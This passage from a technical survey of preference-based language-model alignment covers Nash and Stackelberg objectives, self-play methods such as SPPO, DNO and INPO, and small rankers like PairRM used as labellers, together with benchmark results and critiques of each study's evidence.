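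Scalar rewards don't measure strength of feeling either, because they are fitted to the same choices. A large reward gap means that judges agree on which response is better, even if they care little about the choice. Neither objective distinguishes a mild dislike from a serious harm unless the data records the difference.

Horwitz and colleagues make a related criticism, that two policies can have the same average win rate even if one occasionally fails badly. They replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Their main version covers variation in the opponent's responses, and extensions cover variation across prompts or groups of annotators. They report better safety results with no statistically significant loss in win rate. The method addresses uneven performance, but it still needs a preference model that detects the failures.

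### Finding the equilibrium among sampled responses

In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) present Best-of-Nash, a method that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It samples N responses to a prompt, fills in a matrix of their pairwise comparisons, solves for the Nash mixture by linear programming and draws the answer from that mixture. They also work out how errors in the preference model affect the result.

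Hosseini and colleagues measure failure by the duality gap, which equals 2p − 1, where p is the highest win probability any opponent can achieve against the learned policy. With enough samples, the gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C measures how poorly the base policy covers the possible responses. C equals 1 divided by the base policy's probability of producing the rarest response. With ten equally likely responses and an error of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.3, so no opponent wins more than 65% of the time. With 1,000 equally likely responses and the same error, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Language models can write far more than 1,000 responses, so good results in practice depend on the preference model's errors being less harmful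 than the worst case.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to generate 64 responses to each of 100 prompts per dataset. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each answer with a reference answer in both orders. Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on Reddit summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. On summaries, PairRM worked about as well as a preference model 20 times its size. The baseline was a single unselected response, so these gains include the benefit of choosing among 64 candidates by any reasonable rule.

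### Stackelberg learning: a leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues change the game so that the players take turns. A leader writes a response y, then a follower sees the prompt and y and writes a response y′ intended to beat y. The leader is trained to maximize P(y ≻ y′) and the follower to minimize it, each with its own KL penalty. One language model can play both roles, with the follower's prompt containing the leader's response and a request to improve it.

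Without the penalties, the leader never needs to randomise. It can always choose the response with the highest win probability against the best reply to it, which is the minimax rule for a comparison matrix. In Condorcet's example, that response is the favourite of the largest group. This choice is as unstable as a scalar reward. When the groups are nearly equal, the same one-point shift changes it from A to B.

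The follower is more useful when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. If the three groups are equally large, two samples from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite with probability 0.56, and three samples include it with probability 0.70. A leader and follower produce it with probability 0.67 in two attempts and 1 in three, because the follower moves around the cycle without repeating an answer. But in this small example, sampling from the Nash policy without repeats would do equally well.

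Pásztor and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts from HelpSteer2. The leader tied with a Nash-MD policy, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The follower's revisions beat the Nash-MD policy 59.4% of the time and the leader's responses 60.5% of the time. The follower needs a second generation for each answer, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because when the Nash-MD policy revised its own responses, judges preferred the revision only 49.3% of the time.

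Results were mixed for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat test that adjusts for response length, the leader scored 35.0% and the follower 44.6%, up from 8.8% before training. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, the leader scored 71.7% but the follower only 61.9%. The untrained model also did worse in the follower's role, so the follower's longer prompt may be part of the cause.

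### The Markov chain approach

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, drop the opponent altogether. They consider the Nash objective pessimistic, because it prepares a policy for the worst possible rival. Their method repeatedly replaces the current response y with a new response y′, drawn with probability

T(y → y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) × e^(U(y, y′))

where U is larger when judges prefer y′ to y. The process favours improvements but sometimes moves to a worse response. The share of time it spends on each response settles to a unique long-run distribution, which serves as the trained policy.

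If U is a difference of two rewards, both the Markov chain and the Nash policy reduce to the usual scalar-reward solution. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two also nearly agree when the cyclic part of U is small. The cycle with win probabilities of 0.73 shows how they separate as it grows. Here the reference probabilities are again 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and U is (P(y′ ≻ y) − 0.5)/β:

| β | Method | A | B | C |
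|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nash policy | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 1 | Markov chain | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | Nash policy | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | Markov chain | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Strong cycles also reduce the guaranteed speed of convergence. Each step is guaranteed to remove at least 77% of the remaining distance to the long-run distribution when β = 1, but only 1% when β = 0.1.

When cycles are weak, two steps capture most of their effect. The first step is close to training on a scalar reward equal to each response's average score against the reference policy, and the second adds the main correction for cycles. Koriyama and Liang confirmed in a simulation with 20 possible responses that the two solutions are nearly the same. To use the method on a language model, a developer would still have to train a network to revise a given response with the right probabilities, which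 is much like training a follower.

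## Self-play algorithms that turn win rates into updates

Training a Nash policy requires a rule for changing the policy's probabilities. Most self-play methods for language models start from multiplicative weights, an older update rule from game theory. Each round multiplies every response's probability by the exponential of its win rate against the current policy:

π_(t+1)(y) = π_t(y) × e^(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t

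Here η is the step size, and the normaliser Z_t makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The new policy π_(t+1) maximises the usual KL-penalised objective when the reward is the win rate against the current policy, the reference policy is the current policy, and the penalty has strength 1/η. The reward changes every round because the opponent changes.

### One update on a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.704, as three evenly spaced responses on GPM's circle do. The current policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A's win rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.704 + 0.1 × 0.296 = 0.541. With a step size of 1, the update is:

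| Response | Old probability | Win rate | Multiplier before normalising | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.541 | 1.717 | 0.624 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.398 | 1.489 | 0.270 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.561 | 1.753 | 0.106 |

The new policy beats the old one 50.4% of the time, but it is further from the Nash policy, which gives each response probability one third. It is also easier to beat, since always answering C wins 57.2% of the time against it, up from 56.1% against the old policy.

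C has the largest multiplier because it beats A, the most common response. Once C becomes common, B starts to gain, and then A does, so the policy circles from A to C to B and back. Near the equal mix, a full cycle takes about 54 updates at this step size and leaves the policy about 45% further from that mix than when the cycle began. Smaller steps reduce the outward drift, but the policy still circles.

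### Why the average policy converges

Although the current policy circles, the average of all the policies along the way approaches a Nash policy. The proof is short:

1. Take logarithms of the update and add up T rounds. The total change in log π(y) is η times the sum of y's win rates, minus the sum of the log Z_t.
2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the total change is at most log(1/π_1(y)).
3. A policy beats itself exactly half the time, so the win rates average ½ under π_t. Because they also lie between 0 and 1, log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8.
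4. Rearranging shows that y's average win rate over the T rounds is at most ½ + η/8 + log(1/π_1(y))/(ηT).

That average is also y's win rate against the average policy, which picks one of the T policies at random and answers with it. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the amount by which any response's win rate against the average policy can exceed ½ shrinks at the same rate.

This takes many rounds when responses are long. If a 400-token response has a starting probability of e^(−200), it takes 10,000 rounds to guarantee that it wins at most 60% of the time, even with the best step size. The experiments with GPM, HRC and DNO described below used three rounds.

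### SPPO: fitting each response to its win rate

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the update into a loss for training language models. Taking logarithms gives a target for each response:

log [ π_(t+1)(y) / π_t(y) ] = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

The left side is easy to compute, since a language model can report the probability of any given text. The right side has to be estimated. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) samples K responses to each prompt from the current policy and averages each one's preference probabilities against all K. It also replaces log Z_t with the constant η/2, which gives the loss

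[ log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − η ( P̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½ ) ]²

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. Responses that win more than half the time become more likely, and the others become less likely.

A small K makes the estimates noisy. If five samples from the policy above are A, A, A, B and C, A's estimated win rate is 0.50 instead of 0.541, so its target is no change.

The constant is accurate only for small steps. In the example, log Z_t is 0.502 and η/2 is 0.5, so the targets imply new probabilities that add up to 1.002. With a step size of 10, they would add up to about 1.2. Huang and colleagues list a regularisation setting of 0.001 for their SPPO runs. If this is 1/η, as in Wu and colleagues' notation, the step size was 1,000. An exact update of that size would move nearly all the probability to C, the next would move it to B, and later updates would continue around the cycle. One pass over the data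 at a low learning rate presumably stops far short of the exact update, so the optimiser settings probably determine how far the policy moves.

Wu and colleagues chose to fit each response separately because losses such as those of DPO and IPO control only the gap between a winner and a loser. Let a and b be the log-ratios of the winner and loser, divided by η. For a pair with a certain winner, IPO's loss is (a − b − 1)², while SPPO's is (a − ½)² + (b + ½)². If a = −1 and b = −2, both responses have become less likely, but IPO's loss is zero while SPPO's is 4.5. SPPO's loss is zero only when a = ½ and b = −½, which means the winner has become more likely and the loser less likely.

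### What DNO, INPO, GPO and DSPPO change

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO; Rosset et al., 2024) keeps the same update but fits it to pairs of responses. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda et al., 2026) gives its loss as a cross-entropy whose target for two responses is σ(difference in win rates). For C against B in the example, the target is σ(0.561 − 0.398) = 0.54. The model's prediction is σ(difference in log-ratios, divided by η). The normaliser cancels in this difference, so it doesn't need to be estimated.

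The practical version of DNO is much simpler. It samples several responses, adds one from a stronger teacher model, and has an annotator model rate them all. It then trains on pairs with a large enough gap in ratings, using the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference. The annotator gives each response a single number, so the preferences from one round of rating can't contain a cycle.

Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) also trains on pairs but doesn't estimate win rates. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its loss as a squared error on preference pairs. Individual verdicts are enough because their errors average out. Suppose training pushes the gap between the winner's and loser's log-ratios towards η/2. A response that wins 80% of its comparisons is pushed up by η/2 when it wins and down by η/2 when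 it loses, so the average push is 0.3η, which is also SPPO's target for a win rate of 0.8.

General Preference Optimization (GPO), from Zhang and colleagues, replaces win probabilities with preference scores and sets log Z_t to 0, where SPPO sets it to η/2. Both values are η times a policy's average payoff against itself, which is 0 for preference scores and 1/2 for win probabilities. With a Bradley-Terry model, a response's average score is its reward minus the policy's average reward, so GPO becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

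Using scores instead of win probabilities as the payoff can change the Nash policy. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each by a score of 1, while C beats A by 4. The Nash policy chooses B 51% of the time with win probabilities and 67% of the time with scores, because scores keep growing after probabilities level off near 1. An overconfident score on one pair could have the same effect.

Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), from Huang and colleagues, uses SPPO's loss but changes the preference model between iterations. HRC's score is the sum of a scalar part and a vector part, and in iteration t DSPPO uses

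s_t = (1 + λ/√t) × scalar part + (1 − λ/√t) × vector part

With a positive λ, the scalar part has the larger weight at first. Huang and colleagues reason that the policy should learn the general ranking of responses before the cyclic details. As t grows, both weights approach 1, so the average policy still converges to a Nash policy of the full model.

### Methods that aim for the final policy

Developers normally deploy a single checkpoint instead of the average policy. For the final policy to converge, something has to stop the circling. INPO, like Nash-MD, adds a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy. With a penalty of strength β, the exact update that INPO tries to follow is

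π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ) × e^(η P(y ≻ π_t))

The middle factor pulls the policy back towards the reference policy each round. In the example, suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, β is 0.1 and η is 1. When the policy is near the equal mix, each update moves it about 9% closer to that mix, whereas without the penalty each update would move it about 0.7% further away.

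| Method | Payoff | What the loss fits | Policy that converges under exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | win probability | each log-ratio | average |
| DNO | win probability | difference between two log-ratios | average |
| GPO | preference score | each log-ratio | average |
| DSPPO | win probability, from reweighted scores | each log-ratio | average |
| INPO | win probability with a KL penalty | difference between two log-ratios | final |

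INPO's final policy converges to the Nash policy of the penalised game, which can differ from that of the original game. A small β keeps the two close, but Nan and colleagues prove that the number of samples INPO needs can grow exponentially with 1/β, because it compares only responses that the policy already tends to write. In their worst case with β = 0.01, nine billion samples still leave at least a 50% chance that the policy stays far from the solution. Their method adds an explorer policy that looks for opponents the current policy hasn't learned to handle.

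### The 2026 study of DNO

Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation of practical DNO in 2026, using experiments they had run in 2024. They trained two models for three iterations on about 64,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the teacher responses, rated all the candidates and judged the results. The table shows win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length:

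| Model | Before training | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 18.4 |

The Llama model reached 37.0% with DPO on a fixed dataset. Replacing GPT-4o as annotator with a larger open-weight model from the same family kept 62% of the gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral.

Much of the improvement depends on the teacher. In a separate set of Llama runs, the full procedure scored 43.9%. Removing the teacher's responses lowered the score to 37.0%, so self-generated responses alone gave less than half of the gain. Leaving out pairs carried over from earlier iterations lowered the score by about 10 points compared with a matched run. Varying the number of samples per prompt from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points.

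These gains may be partly due to GPT-4o favouring answers like its own. The average answer also grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral, and Tsai and colleagues haven't checked that the length adjustment works for such long answers. Each result comes from a single training run. The results support iterative training on fresh responses, but they can't show a benefit from modelling cycles because the study used one rating per response. Tsai and colleagues also didn't evaluate the average policy, which is the one the theory covers.

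### GPM against a Bradley-Terry model

Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and GPO, taking preferences from either GPM or a Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's answers with its own. These are the results after three iterations:

| Preference model | SPPO: length-adjusted | SPPO: raw | SPPO: answer length | GPO: length-adjusted | GPO: raw | GPO: answer length |
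|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2 billion parameters | 40.01 | 42.12 | 2,136 | 42.21 | 44.20 | 2,151 |
| GPM, 2 billion | 36.06 | 45.61 | 2,498 | 37.74 | 48.25 | 2,582 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1,948 | 40.37 | 38.56 | 1,969 |
| GPM, 8 billion | 39.45 | 41.64 | 2,385 | 38.98 | 41.54 | 3,249 |

GPM had the higher raw win rate in all four comparisons but wrote longer answers, and the Bradley-Terry model led in all four after the length adjustment. Across all three iterations, GPM led after the adjustment in only two of twelve comparisons, both in the first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at detecting the value of comprehensive answers, but a preference for length itself would also produce these results. On MT-Bench, the multi-turn test, the score of the model with the longest answers fell from 8.03 to 7.54 out of 10.

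They also tried dividing the log-ratio in GPO's loss by response length. After one iteration with the small preference models, the adjusted win rates were almost equal, at 45.55% for GPM and 45.51% for Bradley-Terry. Both were lower than with ordinary GPO, and the answers were no shorter.

GPO's advantage over SPPO is also less consistent than Zhang and colleagues state. In the third iteration, GPO did better with the small preference models, but SPPO did better on both measures with the large ones.

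### HRC and DSPPO

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their retrained preference models and added HRC, again using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy. The table gives results after three iterations, first with the 2-billion-parameter preference model and then with the 8-billion-parameter one. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench |
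|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.13 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| Bradley-Terry with SPPO | 40.08 / 40.56 | 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| GPM with SPPO | 40.25 / 41.14 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| HRC with SPPO | 43.00 / 40.62 | 43.6 / 44.6 | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| HRC with DSPPO | 44.75 / 41.90 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 8.24 / 7.86 |

GPM no longer trails the Bradley-Terry model on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, but its leads of 0.17 and 0.58 points are negligible. For comparison, Tsai and colleagues put the standard error of a raw AlpacaEval win rate at up to 1.9 points. GPM also scored the lowest of the four methods on MT-Bench with both preference models.

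With SPPO, the small HRC beat the small Bradley-Terry model by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, but the large HRC led its Bradley-Terry counterpart by only 0.06. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a human annotator on 442 of 500 pairs, so unreliable judging probably doesn't explain the larger gap. Variation between training runs might explain it, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs that could rule this out.

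A further test used the small preference models to train Gemma-2-9B-it, a stronger Google model. HRC with DSPPO reached 52.20% on AlpacaEval, compared with 48.79% for Bradley-Terry with SPPO. The two setups differ in both the preference model and the algorithm.

### How much the vector part contributes

DSPPO's schedule offers a rough test of whether the vector part, which is meant to represent cycles, is responsible for HRC's results. The main experiments used λ = 1, and Huang and colleagues also tried λ = 2. The formula gives these weights:

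| Iteration | Scalar part, λ = 1 | Vector part, λ = 1 | Scalar part, λ = 2 | Vector part, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 | 2.41 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 2.15 | −0.15 |

With λ = 1, the first iteration ignores the vector part and doubles the scalar reward. After one iteration, the scalar part alone scored higher on length-adjusted AlpacaEval than the full HRC score, with 40.33% against 39.72% for the small preference model and 39.84% against 38.58% for the large one. The small model's 3.0-point lead over Bradley-Terry after that iteration therefore can't come from representing cycles while training the policy. On Arena-Hard, however, the full score did better with the small model, at 39.3% against 36.7% for the scalar part alone.

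Setting λ = 2 reverses the vector part's contribution in every iteration. With the large preference model, this gave a final AlpacaEval score of 40.15%, only slightly below the 40.62% reached when both parts had equal weight throughout. The drop should have been much larger if the vector part carried important information about preferences. Settings that emphasised the vector part early did worse, with 38.66% for λ = −1.

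These runs suggest that HRC's downstream gains come mostly from its scalar reward, perhaps because training the reward alongside the vectors improves it or because DSPPO amplifies it. Running SPPO with a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are doubled in the first iteration would help separate these explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't report doing this.

The benchmarks would also miss some benefits of modelling cycles. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each policy with a fixed opponent, whereas a Nash policy is meant to be hard for any opponent to beat. A better test would be to take prompts on which annotators' preferences form persistent cycles, train one policy with HRC's vector part and one without it, and then train a new opponent to beat each. If modelling cycles helps, the policy trained with the vector part should be harder to beat.

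## Small rankers as labellers in iterative training

The preference models in the GPM and HRC experiments had 2 or 8 billion parameters. SPPO used PairRM, a cross-encoder with 0.4 billion parameters, to label responses from policies nearly 20 times its size. The idea came from an earlier training loop that others had built around PairRM.

### The labelling loop

One round of the loop has four steps:

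1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare the responses with the ranker and average each one's scores against the others.
3. Keep the response with the highest average as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser.
4. Train the policy on these pairs, then start the next round with the new policy and a new batch of prompts.

The training step usually uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with both measured against a frozen reference policy. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] in place of each response's reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

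Each round uses fresh responses, so the labels apply to the policy's current output. A fixed dataset can become outdated quickly. Dong and colleagues cite a training run at Anthropic in which responses became, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as probable as under the initial policy.

Five responses per prompt make 10 pairs, so a round with 20,000 prompts takes 200,000 comparisons, or 400,000 if each pair is judged in both orders. A small ranker can easily make that many. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one round for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 66 minutes on eight H100 graphics cards. Generating and labelling the responses took 49 minutes, and training took 16.

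### Snorkel's Mistral model

In January 2024, the data-labelling company Snorkel AI released a chat model made by training Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with three rounds of this loop. In each round, the company sampled five responses to each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with PairRM and trained the model with DPO. It used none of UltraFeedback's own responses.

On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as both judge and opponent, the raw win rate rose from 14.72% to 30.22%, which placed the model third on the leaderboard at the time. Generating 16 answers per prompt and using PairRM to select one raised the win rate to 34.86%, which placed second.

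The average answer also grew from 1,676 to 2,736 characters. Snorkel AI acknowledged that GPT-4-Turbo favours longer answers and that PairRM might too. With the benchmark's adjustment for length, the model scored 26.39% and the original Mistral 17.11%, a gain of 9.3 points instead of 15.5.

### SPPO with PairRM

A few months later, Wu and colleagues adopted the same set-up, splitting about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three portions and sampling five responses to each. They replaced DPO's loss with SPPO's and used PairRM to estimate the win rates it needs. They also ran the loop with DPO and IPO for comparison. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 results after three rounds:

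| Policy | Length-adjusted | Raw | Average characters | Length-adjusted, best of 16 by PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 | 22.45 |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 26.39 | 30.22 | 2,736 | 29.97 |
| Wu and colleagues' DPO run | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 | – |
| Wu and colleagues' IPO run | 20.06 | 22.47 | 2,760 | – |
| Mistral-7B with SPPO | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 | 32.13 |
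| Llama-3-8B before training | 22.92 | 22.57 | 1,899 | – |
| Llama-3-8B with SPPO | 38.77 | 39.85 | 2,066 | – |

SPPO did best with Mistral, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. It led the matched DPO run by 6.2 points but Snorkel's DPO model by only 2.1. The two DPO models used the same ranker and nearly the same procedure, yet they differ by 4.1 points, so implementation details matter a good deal.

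The precise win rates seem to have mattered little, and PairRM probably contributed mainly by choosing which two responses to train on. Wu and colleagues used only the best and worst of the five responses for training, to match earlier work. When they estimated win rates from those two alone, the final length-adjusted score was 28.26%, almost the same as with all five.

Choosing the best of 16 answers with PairRM added 5.3 points for the original Mistral and 3.6 for each of the two trained models. Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO hadn't over-optimised against PairRM, meaning the policy hadn't learned to exploit the ranker's errors. The trained models' gains show that PairRM could still pick answers that GPT-4-Turbo preferred, but they don't rule out damage to abilities that AlpacaEval doesn't measure.

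Some of GPT-4's preferences reached the policy through PairRM. Wu and colleagues also emphasise that training used no supervision from GPT-4 or other stronger models, but this is true only of direct supervision. LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)* lists UltraFeedback among PairRM's training datasets, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. PairRM had probably also trained on comparisons for many of the prompts used to train the policy, which made its task easier than labelling responses to new prompts.

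### How a small judge can improve a larger policy

PairRM can improve Mistral by picking the better of Mistral's own answers, even though it can't supply new facts or write a better answer than Mistral can. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more common. The next round starts from a better policy, so its best answers can be better still.

Dong and colleagues conjecture that this works because a model that judges responses usually generalises better than one that writes them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested a related idea by training a scalar reward model and a DPO policy on the same comparisons, starting from the same language model. A DPO policy can also act as a judge, because its loss treats changes in log-probability as rewards. The reward model identified the best and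 worst of 2 to 16 new responses per prompt more accurately than the DPO policy did.

That helped the policy too. After three rounds of DPO on the separate judge's labels, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy beat its starting version 84.3% of the time, compared with 78.6% after DPO on the original dataset alone. Both methods began with the same comparisons, which a larger reward model had labelled, so the loop had no extra preference data. The experiment supports the claim that judging is easier than writing, but it doesn't show how small a judge can be, because the judge was as large as the policy. It also scored one response at a time.

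Random mistakes also do less harm than you would expect from a ranker's accuracy on ordinary pairs. Suppose the quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution, and the ranker's score for each response is its quality plus an independent random error with the same spread. Given two random responses, this ranker picks the better one 75% of the time. But if it scores five responses, the highest-scoring one is better than the lowest-scoring one about 92% of the time, because their scores are further apart. The remaining wrong labels favour different features on different prompts, so they largely cancel out over 20,000 pairs.

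Systematic errors don't cancel. If the error in this example is a preference for length instead of random noise, the labels are still 92% accurate. But the winner's average advantage in length is now as large as its average advantage in quality, both measured in standard deviations. The policy can learn this pattern, so its answers become longer as well as better.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai also found that more rounds help only if the judge is good enough. They tested the loop with a worse judge by flipping some of the labels in the judge's training data. With 30% flipped, the policy's win rate against the starting policy rose from 53.4% after one round to 67.2% after three. With 45% flipped, it fell from 24.4% to 16.8%. The judge in the 45% case had probably picked up systematic errors, since purely random labels would be unlikely to make the policy this much worse.

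### What S-SPPO corrects

SPPO treats PairRM's win rates as training targets, so overconfident estimates push the policy too hard. Chen and colleagues found that PairRM often gives extreme win rates to pairs whose responses have nearly the same meaning. Their method, S-SPPO, still uses PairRM but moves the target closer to one half when the responses are similar:

corrected win rate = ½ + (1 − S) × (PairRM's win rate − ½)

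S is the similarity between the winning and losing responses, as measured by a separate text encoder with 23 million parameters. It runs from 0 for unrelated responses to 1 for identical ones. If PairRM estimates a win rate of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.815 when S = 0.3 and 0.545 when S = 0.9.

S-SPPO also adds a loss term that pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the two responses. Chen and colleagues worry that when many targets are close to one half, the policy could stop distinguishing between responses.

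On Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score over SPPO by 2.2 points with the original version of the judge (from 38.77% to 40.95%) and by 2.7 points with the newer version (from 44.79% to 47.46%). The abstract reports the 47.46% score, which is not comparable with SPPO's 38.77% because the two come from different versions of the judge. Under the newer judge, correcting the win rates alone gave 46.16%, and the representation term alone gave 45.20%.

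On Arena-Hard, the Llama model trained with SPPO fell from 31.0% after the first round to 29.8% after the third. Chen and colleagues call this a collapse, which overstates a drop of 1.2 points, because the benchmark has 500 prompts and sampling error alone is about 2 points. S-SPPO's rise from 30.0% to 31.5% is also within that error.

The correction makes sense when PairRM exaggerates a trivial difference. But developers built side-by-side rankers partly to detect small differences that matter, such as a wrong sign in one of two otherwise identical proofs. A general text encoder may represent those proofs almost identically. Chen and colleagues point out that S-SPPO would then weaken the training signal but not reverse it. S-SPPO scored 78.9% on grade-school mathematics problems and SPPO 78.2%, so the correction did no visible harm there.

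The way both teams use PairRM's output may also cause some of the overconfidence. They apply the logistic function directly to it, which exaggerates every preference if the output is twice the preference score, as training with the usual binary cross-entropy would make it. Halving the output would be an easy correction to try first. S-SPPO also shrinks every target, and the paper's ablations don't include a version that shrinks all targets equally, so similarity may explain only part of the gain.

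### Where small rankers fall short

PairRM's short input limits the length of the answers it can judge. Its basic limit of roughly 1,650 characters per response would cut off an average answer from SPPO's Mistral model, although a short prompt leaves room for most chat answers. Dong and colleagues let their policy write up to 2,048 tokens per response, which is PairRM's limit for the prompt and both responses together.

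The evidence that PairRM favours long answers is mixed. When Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare their final policies, it ranked IPO's answers above SPPO's, although SPPO's did much better with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They attribute this to length, since IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's 2,163. Yet when PairRM picked the best of 16 answers, the average length fell from 1,676 to 1,529 characters for the original Mistral and from 2,736 to 2,616 for Snorkel's model. For SPPO's Mistral model it rose by only 11 characters. PairRM's bias towards length therefore seems weak among answers from a single policy. The training loss also affects length, because the IPO and SPPO policies were trained with the same ranker.

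A small ranker is least reliable on subjects that its training data covers poorly. PairRM scores below chance on RewardBench's Safety section, so using it to label safety prompts could teach a policy not to refuse dangerous requests. Some of the Mistral runs also got worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the original model scored 41.93%, Snorkel's model 36.77% and Wu and colleagues' DPO run 32.30% after three rounds. SPPO reached 42.68% with the same ranker, so poor labels can't fully explain the drops.

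Using the same ranker to select checkpoints makes such problems harder to notice. Wu and colleagues chose their training settings or checkpoints by PairRM's win rate on held-out prompts, as did Chen and colleagues. A policy that exploits PairRM's errors would score higher on this measure. Dong and colleagues more safely considered academic tests and human checks too. They could reach 44.84% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval, but academic scores dropped significantly, so they chose a model that scored 31.3%, after people had checked its answers to some random prompts.

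### Why RLHF Workflow chose its scalar model

Dong and colleagues' pairwise model was clearly better than their scalar one at judging reasoning, but they used the scalar model to label responses in their three-round DPO loop, partly because it needs fewer calls. With 20,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, a scalar model needs 320,000 calls per round, while a pairwise model that compares every pair in both orders needs 4.8 million.

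They also wanted to control response length, which had grown a lot in early experiments, and found it easier to subtract a length penalty from a reward. They considered the scalar model good enough because the two models performed about equally well outside reasoning.

Neither cost nor length control rules out a pairwise labeller. The loop needs only the best and worst responses, and two knockouts can find both. The 16 responses first play eight matches, then the winners play for first place and the losers for last. This takes 22 comparisons instead of 120, though one wrong verdict does more damage. A length penalty also works with pairs:

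s′(y, y′) = s(y, y′) − λ × (length of y − length of y′)

The new score still changes sign when the responses are swapped.

In their loop, the penalty subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each character. This shortened the answers by 42% and raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the Arena-Hard score, which had no length adjustment, fell from 29.1% to 22.1%.

### Stronger labellers

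Changing the labeller can matter as much as changing the training algorithm. When Dong and colleagues replaced their scalar model with UltraRM, the 13-billion-parameter model that roughly matches PairRM on older tests, the AlpacaEval score fell from 31.3% to 20.7%. UltraRM is larger than the model it replaced, so the drop probably comes from its training data and its stronger bias toward long answers. In the 2026 study of DNO, replacing GPT-4o with an open-weight annotator also reduced the gain.

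The evidence on replacing PairRM is less clear. In the GPM experiments, SPPO trained the same Llama-3-8B model with preference models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. After three rounds, the length-adjusted scores ranged from 36.06% to 42.55%, and the 38.77% reached with PairRM is within that range. However, using a different version of the judge changed SPPO's score by 6 points in the S-SPPO tests, so small differences between papers mean little.

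Chen and colleagues argue that comparing every pair with a 100-billion-parameter model would be too expensive, but they don't test this. At Lambert's price of under one cent per label, the 200,000 comparisons needed for five responses per prompt would cost less than $2,000 per round. With 16 responses per prompt, they would cost less than $24,000. Practical DNO rates each response separately, which takes only 100,000 calls for five responses per prompt.

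Researchers now use a range of labellers. S-SPPO still used PairRM in 2026, which made its results easy to compare with SPPO's, while Huang and colleagues used their own, larger models. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tried to avoid the loop by training DPO on a judge's probabilities for the original pairs. This took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for the full loop, but the average win rate against the starting policy and the dataset's preferred responses was 68.0% instead of 72.7%.

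## Pairwise signals in online reinforcement learning

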